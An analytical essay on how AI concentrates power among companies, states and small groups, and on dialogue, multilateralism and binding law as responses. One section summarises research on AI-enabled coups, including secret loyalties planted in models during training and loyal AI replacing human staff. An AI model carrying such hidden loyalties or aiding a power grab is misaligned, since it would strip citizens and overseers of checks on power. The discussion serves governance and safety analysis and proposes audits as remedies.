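# Dialogue, multilateralism and the rule of law as answers to concentrated power over AI

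## How AI concentrates power, and what the proposed answers mean

Power is concentrated when a few people, companies or states can decide matters for many others without effective checks. The worry about artificial intelligence (AI) is that those who own the chips, train the best models or command the agencies that use them will gain this kind of power. Many governments, lawyers, religious leaders and civil society groups answer that states should negotiate, build shared institutions and write binding law. Critics reply that such efforts would fail, or would hand the same power to new officials.

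People in this debate often use "concentrated power" to describe four different problems: a company dominating markets and public life, a government dominating its own citizens, a few states dominating the rest of the world, and a small group inside a company or government dominating everyone, including its own colleagues. A remedy for one may do nothing for another, or make it worse. For example, a law that strengthens a government against its technology companies may leave citizens more exposed to that government, and a treaty that gives poorer states a share of computing power does not affect who gives the orders inside a laboratory.

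### Companies over markets and public life

The concentration of power starts with the cost of building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each one needs a very large number of specialised chips running together in data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks what goes into AI development, reports in *Topic Overview* (2026) that each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and that demand still exceeds supply. It estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public, it disclosed $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure, as *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the same filing and put the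 company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the largest firms can spread the cost over the most users, while a newcomer has to raise the money before it has any customers.

Fewer companies control the supply chain for AI chips than the market for models. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The American company Nvidia controls most of the market for AI chips, and its products account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the remainder. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues in its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that these firms are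 not accountable to either the state that uses a model or the state that trains it, so rules about applications cannot affect their decisions. This is slightly overstated, since the US government uses export controls to decide which chips Nvidia may sell to China, but it seems about right for most other governments.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, or "compute", at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share consists of chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. These estimates draw on company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports, so a difference of a point or two between firms means little. Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents,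 multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations relative to Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. Stanford HAI estimates that the world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

Owning compute is also different from using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they run on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories. Google and Meta use a good deal of it to choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. This is the clearest way that market power becomes power over public life, because a handful of firms decide what reaches billions of people and, increasingly,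 what an assistant will answer, and those people have no vote on either.

A small team with less money can build a model that nearly matches much larger ones on some tasks. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than xAI's Grok 4. It achieves comparable results on several benchmarks because its developers carefully selected and cleaned the training data. But a small team would still need the chips to serve hundreds of millions of people or to train the most capable model of its day.

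### A few states over the rest

Compute is more concentrated by country. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries, and some of it sits in data centres that American companies have built abroad. The gap is widening, with the United States taking 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are weaker, partly because of US export controls.

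Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a lower estimate for China, with Chinese companies owning just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025. That estimate counts chips by owner, regardless of location, and excludes smuggled ones. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Domestic production does not close the gap, as Epoch expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

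People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it, so other states depend on them (GZERO Media, *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, 2026). A hospital or tax office that uses a foreign model in a foreign cloud relies on a company that can raise the price, change the terms or end the service. It also relies on the company's home government, which can order the company to do any of these.

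Hosting a factory or data centre is a weaker remedy for concentrated power over AI than it appears. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and identifies the positions each country occupies. Companies headquartered in Switzerland have links to nine positions, while Swiss territory hosts one. Companies headquartered in Vietnam have links to one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link is enough to establish that a government controls anything.

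The United States also depends on China for chipmaking supplies. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, reported that China possesses some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and that more than 5% of the equipment and materials US chipmakers buy originates there. In Epoch's modelling, though, China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply. The two leading states can therefore hurt each other, though not equally, and most other states cannot hurt either of them.

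### Governments over their citizens

Watching a population used to take many people. By 1989 the East German secret police had around 90,000 full-time staff for a country of about 16 million, and it still could not read everything it collected. Software that can transcribe calls, recognise faces and summarise private messages removes much of that labour cost, so a government can watch its whole population for what it once spent on watching a few people.

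According to the legal and policy journal Just Security, governments already use AI to surveil dissidents, track undocumented immigrants, influence elections and allocate scarce resources. The list introduces a collection of essays and gives no case evidence, so it shows the range of the concern better than its scale. As the last use shows, coercion is only part of the concern. An agency that uses a model to decide who gets housing or a benefit also has power over applicants, and it has more if nobody can explain the decision or hear an appeal.

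### A small group over everyone else

Rulers have always needed other people to collect taxes, run prisons and, at worst, fire on crowds, and any of those people can refuse. A coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. They reasoned that once AI systems can do the work of officials, analysts, engineers and soldiers, a leader would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Human staff have their own consciences and loyalties, whereas an AI system's loyalties depend on whoever trains and instructs it. A person who controls enough of these systems would then control what a large organisation can do, without persuading its members.

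"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or of a company could openly replace staff with systems loyal to that leader rather than to the law or the office. Someone with access to the training process could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might then spread through an army or a civil service before anybody noticed. Or a few people could, for a time, have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design and cyberattack. The paper's proposed remedies include rules against AI systems that assist a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several parties access to the strongest systems so that each can check the others.

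The argument that AI could enable a coup describes a possible mechanism, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. AI would have to replace enough people, including armed ones, and the plotters would have to keep their advantage while rival companies, agencies and models still existed. Replacing staff with AI could also make a coup harder. If developers trained a system to refuse unlawful orders, and the training held, it would refuse them in every office where it worked, which no one can promise of human staff. This protection would depend on who decides how the developers train the system and who can inspect the result.

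### A worked example: who controls Anthropic

Part of the answer is public for one frontier company, Anthropic, because it had to disclose its structure to sell shares. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total.

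The holders of two special shares control Anthropic, though neither share carries any claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, whose role is to help balance profit against the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The single Class F share, held by a company whose only members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Employees have votes on certain limited matters. Public investors can never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote, and Anthropic warns them that they will generally be unable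 to affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote".

At most seven founders control how the Class F share votes, and any four of them can decide its vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority forms among them, the share follows the split in the public vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders could give away 98% of their stock and keep their say in how the share votes.

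The seven founders' control of Anthropic ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, which could be a long way off. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founders may also name confidential, ranked successors. Depending on how those successors count towards the three, the arrangement might outlast the founders' careers.

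The trust's share has no end date. Four of its five seats were filled in October 2026, by the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, before the offering the trustees chose their own successors, and the trust's governing agreement was not public. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

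This arrangement partly concentrates power and partly checks it. Shares with unequal votes are common in the industry. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to a count by the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic defends its own version by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and a board majority that answers to disinterested trustees may well resist pressure for profit better than an ordinary board would. The founders and the trust can also obstruct each other to some degree. But nobody outside the company chose the seven founders or the four trustees. Their power is a matter of corporate governance for investors, but it is closer to a constitutional matter for citizens whose country runs its public services on such a company's models.

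### The terms of the proposed answers

In this debate, dialogue means organised talks among governments, often joined by companies, scientists and civil society, that need not end in an agreement. The main example is the United Nations' yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will next meet in New York in May 2027. Every state may take part. An Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works alongside it, with 40 experts who assess evidence but do not make rules.

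The political scientist Robert Keohane defined multilateralism in 1990 as the practice of coordinating national policies in groups of three or more states. Two years later John Ruggie objected that counting participants leaves out what matters, which is that the states coordinate on the basis of "generalized" principles that "specify appropriate conduct for a class of actions" (quoted in Natorski 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Three governments that agree privately to deny chips to a fourth meet Keohane's definition but probably not Ruggie's, because they have singled out one country and have not stated a rule that also binds themselves. Ruggie's definition is the more relevant one for concentrated power, since a general rule also limits the strong states that helped to write it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights,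 democracy and the rule of law is an example. It opened for signature in September 2024, states outside Europe may join, and its general obligations are the same for every party. Scholars use the term minilateralism for cooperation among a few chosen states, which others may join later.

The rule of law is the principle that public, general rules bind everyone, including governments and the strongest private actors, and that independent courts apply them. Legal philosophers have set more exacting conditions, such as Lon Fuller's tests of legality. A government that enforces the law against its citizens but exempts itself violates the principle. In February 2020, a court in The Hague held the Dutch government to the law over its use of an automated system. It struck down the legal basis of SyRI, which combined personal data from many public agencies to flag people for possible benefit fraud,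 because the legislation violated the right to private life.

Soft law consists of declarations, principles and codes that states or companies endorse without a legal duty to follow them. One example is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which its 194 member states are putting into practice. Binding law, such as statutes and treaties in force, creates legal duties. The European Union's AI Act applies directly in every member state, and companies that break it can be fined. A treaty such as the Framework Convention binds only the states that ratify it, and only once it enters into force for them.

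These categories cut across one another, which causes a fair amount of confusion. UNESCO's Recommendation is multilateral but not binding, while American export controls on chips are binding but were written by one government. Most of what states have agreed on AI so far is soft law, as Natorski's survey of international frameworks up to mid-2025 shows. Even where companies and civil society groups take part, governments still set the agenda and make the decisions.

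Four positions have formed around these terms. Supporters of dialogue among all states want every country to have a say in global AI governance through universal forums such as the United Nations. Many governments hold this view, and a papal encyclical expresses it. Supporters of binding law want companies and governments to have legal duties that courts and regulators can enforce. Supporters of the small-group approach want a few capable or like-minded states to agree first and the rest to join later. Opponents of global governance argue that it would fail, or that if it succeeded, it would itself concentrate power.

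## The case for dialogue and cooperation among all states

Supporters of dialogue among all states object that a few companies and governments make the decisions about AI while people everywhere live with the results. Their case runs in five steps:

1. AI's effects cross borders.
2. Most of the people who bear those effects have no say over the companies and governments that cause them.
3. No single state can govern the technology.
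4. Only a forum open to every state can make rules that all of them have reason to accept.
5. Rivals have to start talking before they trust each other, because silence between them is dangerous.

### From cross-border harm to a forum for everyone

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026 that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents, a program that acts on its own, hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency (allAfrica, 2026). In such a case, Barbadians could lose their savings because of decisions made in a foreign laboratory, under laws they have no say in.

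An advisory body of experts made the argument in general terms in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The United Nations chose the body's 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations. The body argued that companies gather minerals and training data from around the world and sell general-purpose models across borders, while national laws stop at the border. A leading company can often do more to prevent harm in a country by changing its model before release than that country's government can do alone.

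To measure who has a say, the body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the Western group. The figure of seven means little, because one initiative was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, which no other country could have joined. The figure of 118 is stronger evidence of exclusion, although the count leaves out UNESCO's Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions.

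In his speech opening the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence in Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described the result as an experiment on whole societies, "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

Political theorists call the idea behind this complaint the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect their interests. The principle explains why excluding people wrongs them, but its practical implications are less clear. AI affects almost everybody in some way, so taken literally, the principle would give everybody a say over nearly everything an AI company does. The principle also concerns people, whereas a seat at the UN goes to a government. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, gets the same seat as India, with more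 than 1.4 billion, and a ruler who never consults anyone gets one too. A seat is also not the only way to protect people. Mottley wants the power to switch a model off to be "a condition of the sale", which would not require a global forum if a country as small as Barbados could get its supplier to agree. It probably could not do so alone, which is a reason for small countries to bargain together.

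It seems right that no single state can govern how people use AI. Once a company has released a model that anyone can download, no government can control its use in every country. But a few states could exert considerable control over how companies build frontier models, since most AI compute is in the United States and a single Dutch firm makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. The advisory body expected any such control to weaken as the technology spreads. Even if it lasted, there would still be a case for a universal forum, though it would rest more on fairness than on necessity. The American government might be able to stop a laboratory from releasing the agent that robs the Barbadian bank, but it answers to American voters and has little reason to give Barbadian losses as much weight as American ones.

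The forum should include every state because a government will find it harder to dismiss a rule as a foreign imposition if it helped to write it. If the rule covers every country, companies also cannot escape it by moving to a lax one. In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, a speech in Shanghai, Guterres (2026) argued that "systems that cross borders need standards that cross borders". But including every state from the start may not be the only way to get widely accepted rules. A small group might write a rule good enough for outsiders to accept later, and a forum of 193 states might agree on nothing, or on something too vague to matter. The advisory body itself found it "understandable" that early efforts had been selective, and argued that wide representation matters more as governance matures.

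The argument for dialogue between rivals is that silence is dangerous, because a government that cannot talk to its rival has to guess what the rival is building and why, and may guess wrong. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that new technology has greatly shortened the time between getting information and acting on it. He concluded that states should show restraint under pressure and leave diplomacy enough time to work, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026). Silence also makes it harder to slow down, because a company or country that pauses alone cannot tell whether its rivals have paused too. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres warned in September that isolated pauses which nobody can verify would not solve the problem.

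The Cold War offers some support for dialogue between rivals. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. They wanted the line because they did not trust each other. But only two governments needed to be on it, so the example is weak evidence that every state should take part in dialogue.

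### The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*

*Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, gives one of the fullest statements of the case for dialogue and cooperation among all states. The Vatican presented the encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on 25 May 2026. Leo addressed it to Catholics and "all men and women of goodwill", and placed it in a tradition of social teaching that Leo XIII began in 1891.

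Leo writes that states used to direct most innovation, but its main drivers are now private companies, often transnational ones with more resources than many governments. Whoever controls the platforms, data and computing power decides who gets access, what people see and who can take part. When a few companies hold this power, it tends to become opaque and to escape public oversight.

Leo's remedy draws on subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level able to take them well. Catholic teaching has often used it to protect families, towns and associations from an overbearing state, but Leo applies it to technology companies. He argues in paragraph 71 that in the digital world "the highest level is not the State" but the large companies that set the conditions of everyday life, so they must stop imposing decisions from above. He asks for independent checks, transparent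 algorithms, fair access to data and ways to seek redress. States and transnational institutions should make the rules that secure these things, so that schools, local communities and religious bodies have a voice in choices about jobs, services and data.

This partly repairs the all-affected principle, because it gives communities a voice of their own in addition to their government's seat. It also limits what Leo can ask of global institutions. A UN agency that wrote detailed rules for how every school may use AI would violate subsidiarity much as a company does. Leo seems to accept this, since he wants international bodies to protect the common good "without compromising the legitimate diversity of peoples and nations".

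Leo does not think appeals to ethics are enough. In paragraph 106 he calls for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and politicians who do not abdicate their responsibility. He also defends adopting AI more slowly at times, because laws and institutions take longer to develop than the technology. He therefore agrees a good deal with supporters of binding law. He treats dialogue as the way states arrive at shared rules, not a substitute for them.

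Leo also challenges how companies approach alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. He writes that a more moral AI "is not enough if that morality is determined by a ...". If a company trains its assistant to answer questions about abortion in a certain way, hundreds of millions of people may receive that company's judgment, and few of them will know that it made one. Leo wants open discussion of the ethical frameworks behind such choices, and shared standards of social justice to test them against. He does not explain who would hold this discussion or how it would end when societies disagree, as they deeply do about abortion, which he himself considers gravely wrong.

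Leo's most striking demand, in paragraph 110, is to "disarm" AI, by which he means more than weapons. States and companies race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets to dominate markets or other countries, and Leo wants to free AI from that way of thinking. Disarming AI means rejecting the assumption "that technical power automatically confers the right to govern", breaking monopolistic control and opening the technology to debate, without giving it up. Cusimano Love (2026), in *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical*, an essay on an arms control website, reads the letter as a call to governments, multilateral organisations, citizens and AI builders not to leave the pivotal decisions to technology elites.

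The proposal is incomplete as arms control, though. A disarmament treaty normally specifies what each side gives up, and often how the others can verify it, but Leo specifies neither for civilian AI. He is more specific about war, where he rules out leaving lethal decisions to machines and insists that investigators be able to reconstruct how a system reached each decision.

Leo blames the lack of progress on a "culture of power", in which the ability to dominate sets the agenda. After 1989, he argues, countries tied their economies together without building political institutions to match, and trusted markets to bring peace and democracy. A nationalist and fundamentalist backlash followed, along with "a disorderly and conflict-ridden multipolarism". Governments now often weaken or bypass the courts that settle disputes between states and try war crimes. International institutions have structural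 faults, but governments also lack the will to support and reform them. Leo thinks deterrence is more fragile than it was in the Cold War because many more parties can now start or widen a conflict.

He wants a "culture of negotiation" to replace it. Diplomats should talk to every party, including those others consider inconvenient or illegitimate. They should also negotiate rules for cyberspace, where a victim often cannot tell who attacked and may retaliate against the wrong country. In paragraph 226 he calls international organisations, and the United Nations in particular, essential to this work.

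### What survives without the theology

Leo grounds his argument in Christian doctrine. He holds that every person has infinite dignity because God wills and loves each one. He also holds that God gave the earth's goods to the whole human family, so the right to private property always comes second to everyone's right to use those goods. Leo now counts patents, algorithms, digital platforms and data among these goods.

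Most of the case does not need these premises. Whether AI's effects cross borders is a question of fact. The claim that affected people deserve a say depends on some idea of equal human worth, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights affirms without mentioning God. Leo agrees that reason can discover universal values and that people with different ideologies can reach basic agreements. Self-interest is enough reason to talk to rivals, since neither side gains from an accidental war.

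Two of Leo's claims lose more support than the others among readers who don't share his religious beliefs. Anyone who doubts that God gave the earth's goods to all needs another reason to treat a company's technology as partly common property. Leo gives one for data, which is that many people contributed to it, but that reason does not easily apply to a chip that one company designed and paid for.

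The other is his confidence that peace is "always possible". He points to peacemakers in dark periods of history, but ultimately relies on what he calls theological hope. A secular supporter would do better to claim that negotiation is usually worth trying, which is easier to defend and still supports most of what Leo asks governments to do.

### What different supporters want from it

At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 national leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). However, they do not all want the same thing from a global forum.

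Guterres worries most about power leaving governments altogether. He said in Bridgetown that power used to shift from one country to another but is now moving to "a small number of companies and persons". He called on states to begin talks on a common framework for AI risks, with shared approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants the framework within a year. In Geneva he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he thinks earned public trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account". The comparison supports accountability better than it supports dialogue, because much of that trust came from national regulators who could ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug.

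China also wants the UN at the centre, but it puts more weight on equality between states. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi called for "true multilateralism", a global framework based on consensus, and help for developing countries so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Fu told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology and that states should avoid "erecting technological barriers" (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026).

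These phrases fit American export controls on chips, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, took Xi's speech as a dig at them. China's clear interest in ending the controls does not make the complaint wrong. When one country decides who may buy the best chips, it holds the kind of power that supporters of a universal forum object to. But China itself has the second-largest share of the world's AI compute, and the day before Xi spoke it launched its own AI organisation in Shanghai, which Stanciuc describes as a rival body. Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of developing countries, but launching it was a little odd for a government that wants the UN to be the main channel.

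The larger difference concerns citizens' rights. The advisory body wanted global rules to be based on human rights law, and consultations with governments, companies and civil society found more support for this than for any of its other principles. Xi did not mention human rights in his four proposals. Fu opposed using a technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs. A ban on such interference is a reasonable protection for weak countries, but if read broadly, it would also shield a government that uses AI to watch its own people.

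At a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, Russia's delegate argued that each state should decide its own controls on AI and that talks should be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. France, which chaired the meeting, wanted states to write rules together within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Both governments can say they support dialogue. But requiring consensus for every decision would let any single state block a rule, and purely intergovernmental talks would leave companies and civil society without a formal role.

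Developing countries often make more practical requests. Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed stronger institutions to manage AI risks and regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Mottley argued that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also reported support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

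Widening access to AI can conflict with keeping it safe. If more countries have AI chips, there are more places where someone could run a dangerous model, but safety rules strict enough to prevent that might shut out countries that start later. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt with a similar problem by promising help with peaceful nuclear energy to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. A universal forum on AI would probably need a similar bargain.

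### Is the view naive about force?

Critics think that relying on dialogue is unrealistic. They argue that the states with the most advanced AI expect military and economic advantages from it and will not give those up at the request of a pope or a Secretary-General. Talks could even help less scrupulous states, which can keep building while others hold back.

Leo replies in paragraph 218 by rejecting both idealism and cynicism. Idealists, he argues, pick the facts that suit their convictions. Cynics notice that force often prevails and conclude that it always will, which "confuses observation with resignation". In his view, a healthy realist starts from each party's interests, fears and power, works out what they could achieve, and then relies on "credible institutions, verifiable guarantees, patient negotiations" and the protection of civilians. Leo does not ask any state to disarm alone.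 He calls the theory of just war outdated, but he keeps a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense".

This is a good answer to the claim that force always decides, but a weaker answer to the problem of cheating. Preventing cheating depends on the "verifiable guarantees", and Leo does not explain how one state could check what another is training inside a closed data centre. His example of a broad treaty is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021 and has the backing of more than seventy countries. He welcomes it but admits that it may remain largely symbolic because the major nuclear powers have not agreed to it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness, and the United States rejects global governance of AI.

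The objection is weaker against dialogue itself. Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a country's power grid and nobody knows who launched it. A government that expects the worst of its rival has even more reason to want a way to ask that rival about the attack before retaliating.

### Does it ask too much of the UN?

Both Leo and Guterres acknowledge weaknesses in the UN. Leo writes that they "reveal the need for profound reforms", and that technical adjustments will not be enough while nations are in a crisis of convictions and values. Guterres concedes that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately ..." to deal with the shift of power to companies. But he argues that the UN still has the legitimacy to lead because no other body represents the whole world.

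However, legitimacy does not supply the missing capacity. Reform needs governments with a shared will to carry it out, and the lack of that will is part of what weakened the UN. Leo's answer to this problem is mostly moral persuasion, which may work over decades, but Guterres wants a framework within a year.

The advisory body avoided much of the difficulty by keeping its recommendations modest. It proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund and some other forms of support, with a small office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate them, and it expected national and regional authorities to do much of the practical work. It reported feedback that monitoring, verification and enforcement powers would first require states to accept treaty obligations, and that the case for such powers over AI as a technology was "not yet made".

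The objection is therefore strongest against plans for the UN to inspect laboratories, and much weaker against having it bring governments together and give them the same evidence, which is roughly the purpose of the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. But a seat in Geneva does not enable Barbados to make a foreign laboratory pay for the damage to a hacked bank, so most of the original complaint remains.

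## The case for binding law over companies and governments

Supporters of binding law want duties that courts can enforce against both the companies that build AI systems and the governments that use them. They argue, from an old idea about freedom, that unchecked power is wrong even when decent people hold it.

### Why good intentions are not enough

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive this idea. His *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) compares three accounts of what makes a choice unfree. Thomas Hobbes thought an obstacle takes away people's freedom only if it stops them doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to like prison. For Berlin, a choice is free only if all the doors are open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Pettit adds that open doors are not enough if a doorkeeper can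 shut them at will, because anyone who walks through does so by the doorkeeper's permission.

Pettit defines domination as a party's power to interfere in another's choices at its own discretion, with little difficulty or danger, whether or not the party ever uses it. Freedom as non-domination is the absence of such power. Roman writers held that a slave with a kindly master was still a slave. American colonists similarly reasoned that a parliament that could tax them one penny without their consent could also take their last penny, as Pettit recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003).

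Managers of a hospital that relies on a company's AI model have good reason to keep the company happy and to hesitate before criticising it in public, even if the company never ends the service. A voluntary code does not change this, since the company can withdraw the code as easily as the service.

But domination comes in degrees. If the hospital could easily switch suppliers, the company would have little hold over it. The argument is much stronger for people who cannot leave, such as an applicant whose benefits office uses the model, or anyone a laboratory endangers by building something it cannot control. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The test is vague, but by its standard the hospital's managers probably have too little protection.

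Pettit wants law to restrain companies, but he recognizes that a state strong enough to do this can also dominate its citizens. His second test, which applies to governments, is whether people who lose out under a law can regard it as tough luck rather than a sign that the lawmakers are hostile or indifferent to them. They can do so only if they share control over the lawmakers equally with everyone else, through elections, independent courts, a free press and public agencies that publish reliable figures. The "kill switch" that Mottley wants for Barbados would need limits of this kind. Without a legal definition of an emergency and a court to review the switch's use, Barbadians would depend on their government's goodwill as well as the companies'.

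### Fuller's eight tests

Writing down a ruler's whims does not make them law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight principles that a system of rules must at least roughly satisfy to work as law. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Law* restates them in plain words. AI companies have usage policies that set out who may use their models and for what. These policies work a little like law for customers, so it is fair to judge them by Fuller's principles.

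1. **General.** Rules should cover kinds of conduct, not named people. Usage policies mostly do, but companies also make private deals. In 2024 Anthropic announced contractual exceptions to its policy for selected government agencies.
2. **Public.** Anyone can read the policies online. Outsiders usually cannot read the contracts with large customers, or all the instructions and filters that determine what a model refuses.
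3. **Prospective.** A company should not punish customers for something its rules allowed at the time. If it reserves the right to suspend any account it considers harmful, customers may learn the rule from the penalty.
4. **Clear.** A ban on "deceptive" content leaves a novelist who is writing a confidence trickster's letters to guess.
5. **Consistent.** A security team cannot follow a policy that invites it to test its own software for weaknesses and elsewhere forbids code that exploits them.
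6. **Possible to obey.** A small firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model cannot guarantee that none of its users will ever misuse it.
7. **Stable.** In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy. One change does not make a policy unstable, but customers had no way to prevent it and could not prevent the next.
8. **Applied as announced.** This is the hardest test for outsiders to check, because the company usually investigates the breach, decides the case and hears any appeal.

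A careful company could meet all eight of Fuller's requirements, and its rules might well be clearer than much legislation. It would still dominate its customers in Pettit's sense, because it would go on writing, interpreting and changing the rules by itself. A usage policy seems closer to what Fuller called "managerial direction", the way an organisation runs its own affairs, than to law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) draws a related contrast between the rule of law, under which ruler and ruled both have obligations to the law, and rule *by* law, under which a ruler uses law to control others and accepts few obligations in return. A company that governs by its own policy is at best practising rule by law.

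### What Bingham includes

Fuller's tests concern the form of rules and set few limits on what the rules may do to people. Tom Bingham, then the United Kingdom's senior law lord, gave a broader account in his November 2006 lecture *The Rule of Law*. He argued that public laws should bind "all persons and authorities within the state, whether public or private" (Bingham, 2006).

In the text published by Cambridge's Centre for Public Law, Bingham breaks the rule of law into eight sub-rules. Several resemble Fuller's tests, but he also requires the law to protect fundamental human rights. In his view, a state that savagely persecuted part of its population would not observe the rule of law, however carefully it drafted and followed its statutes.

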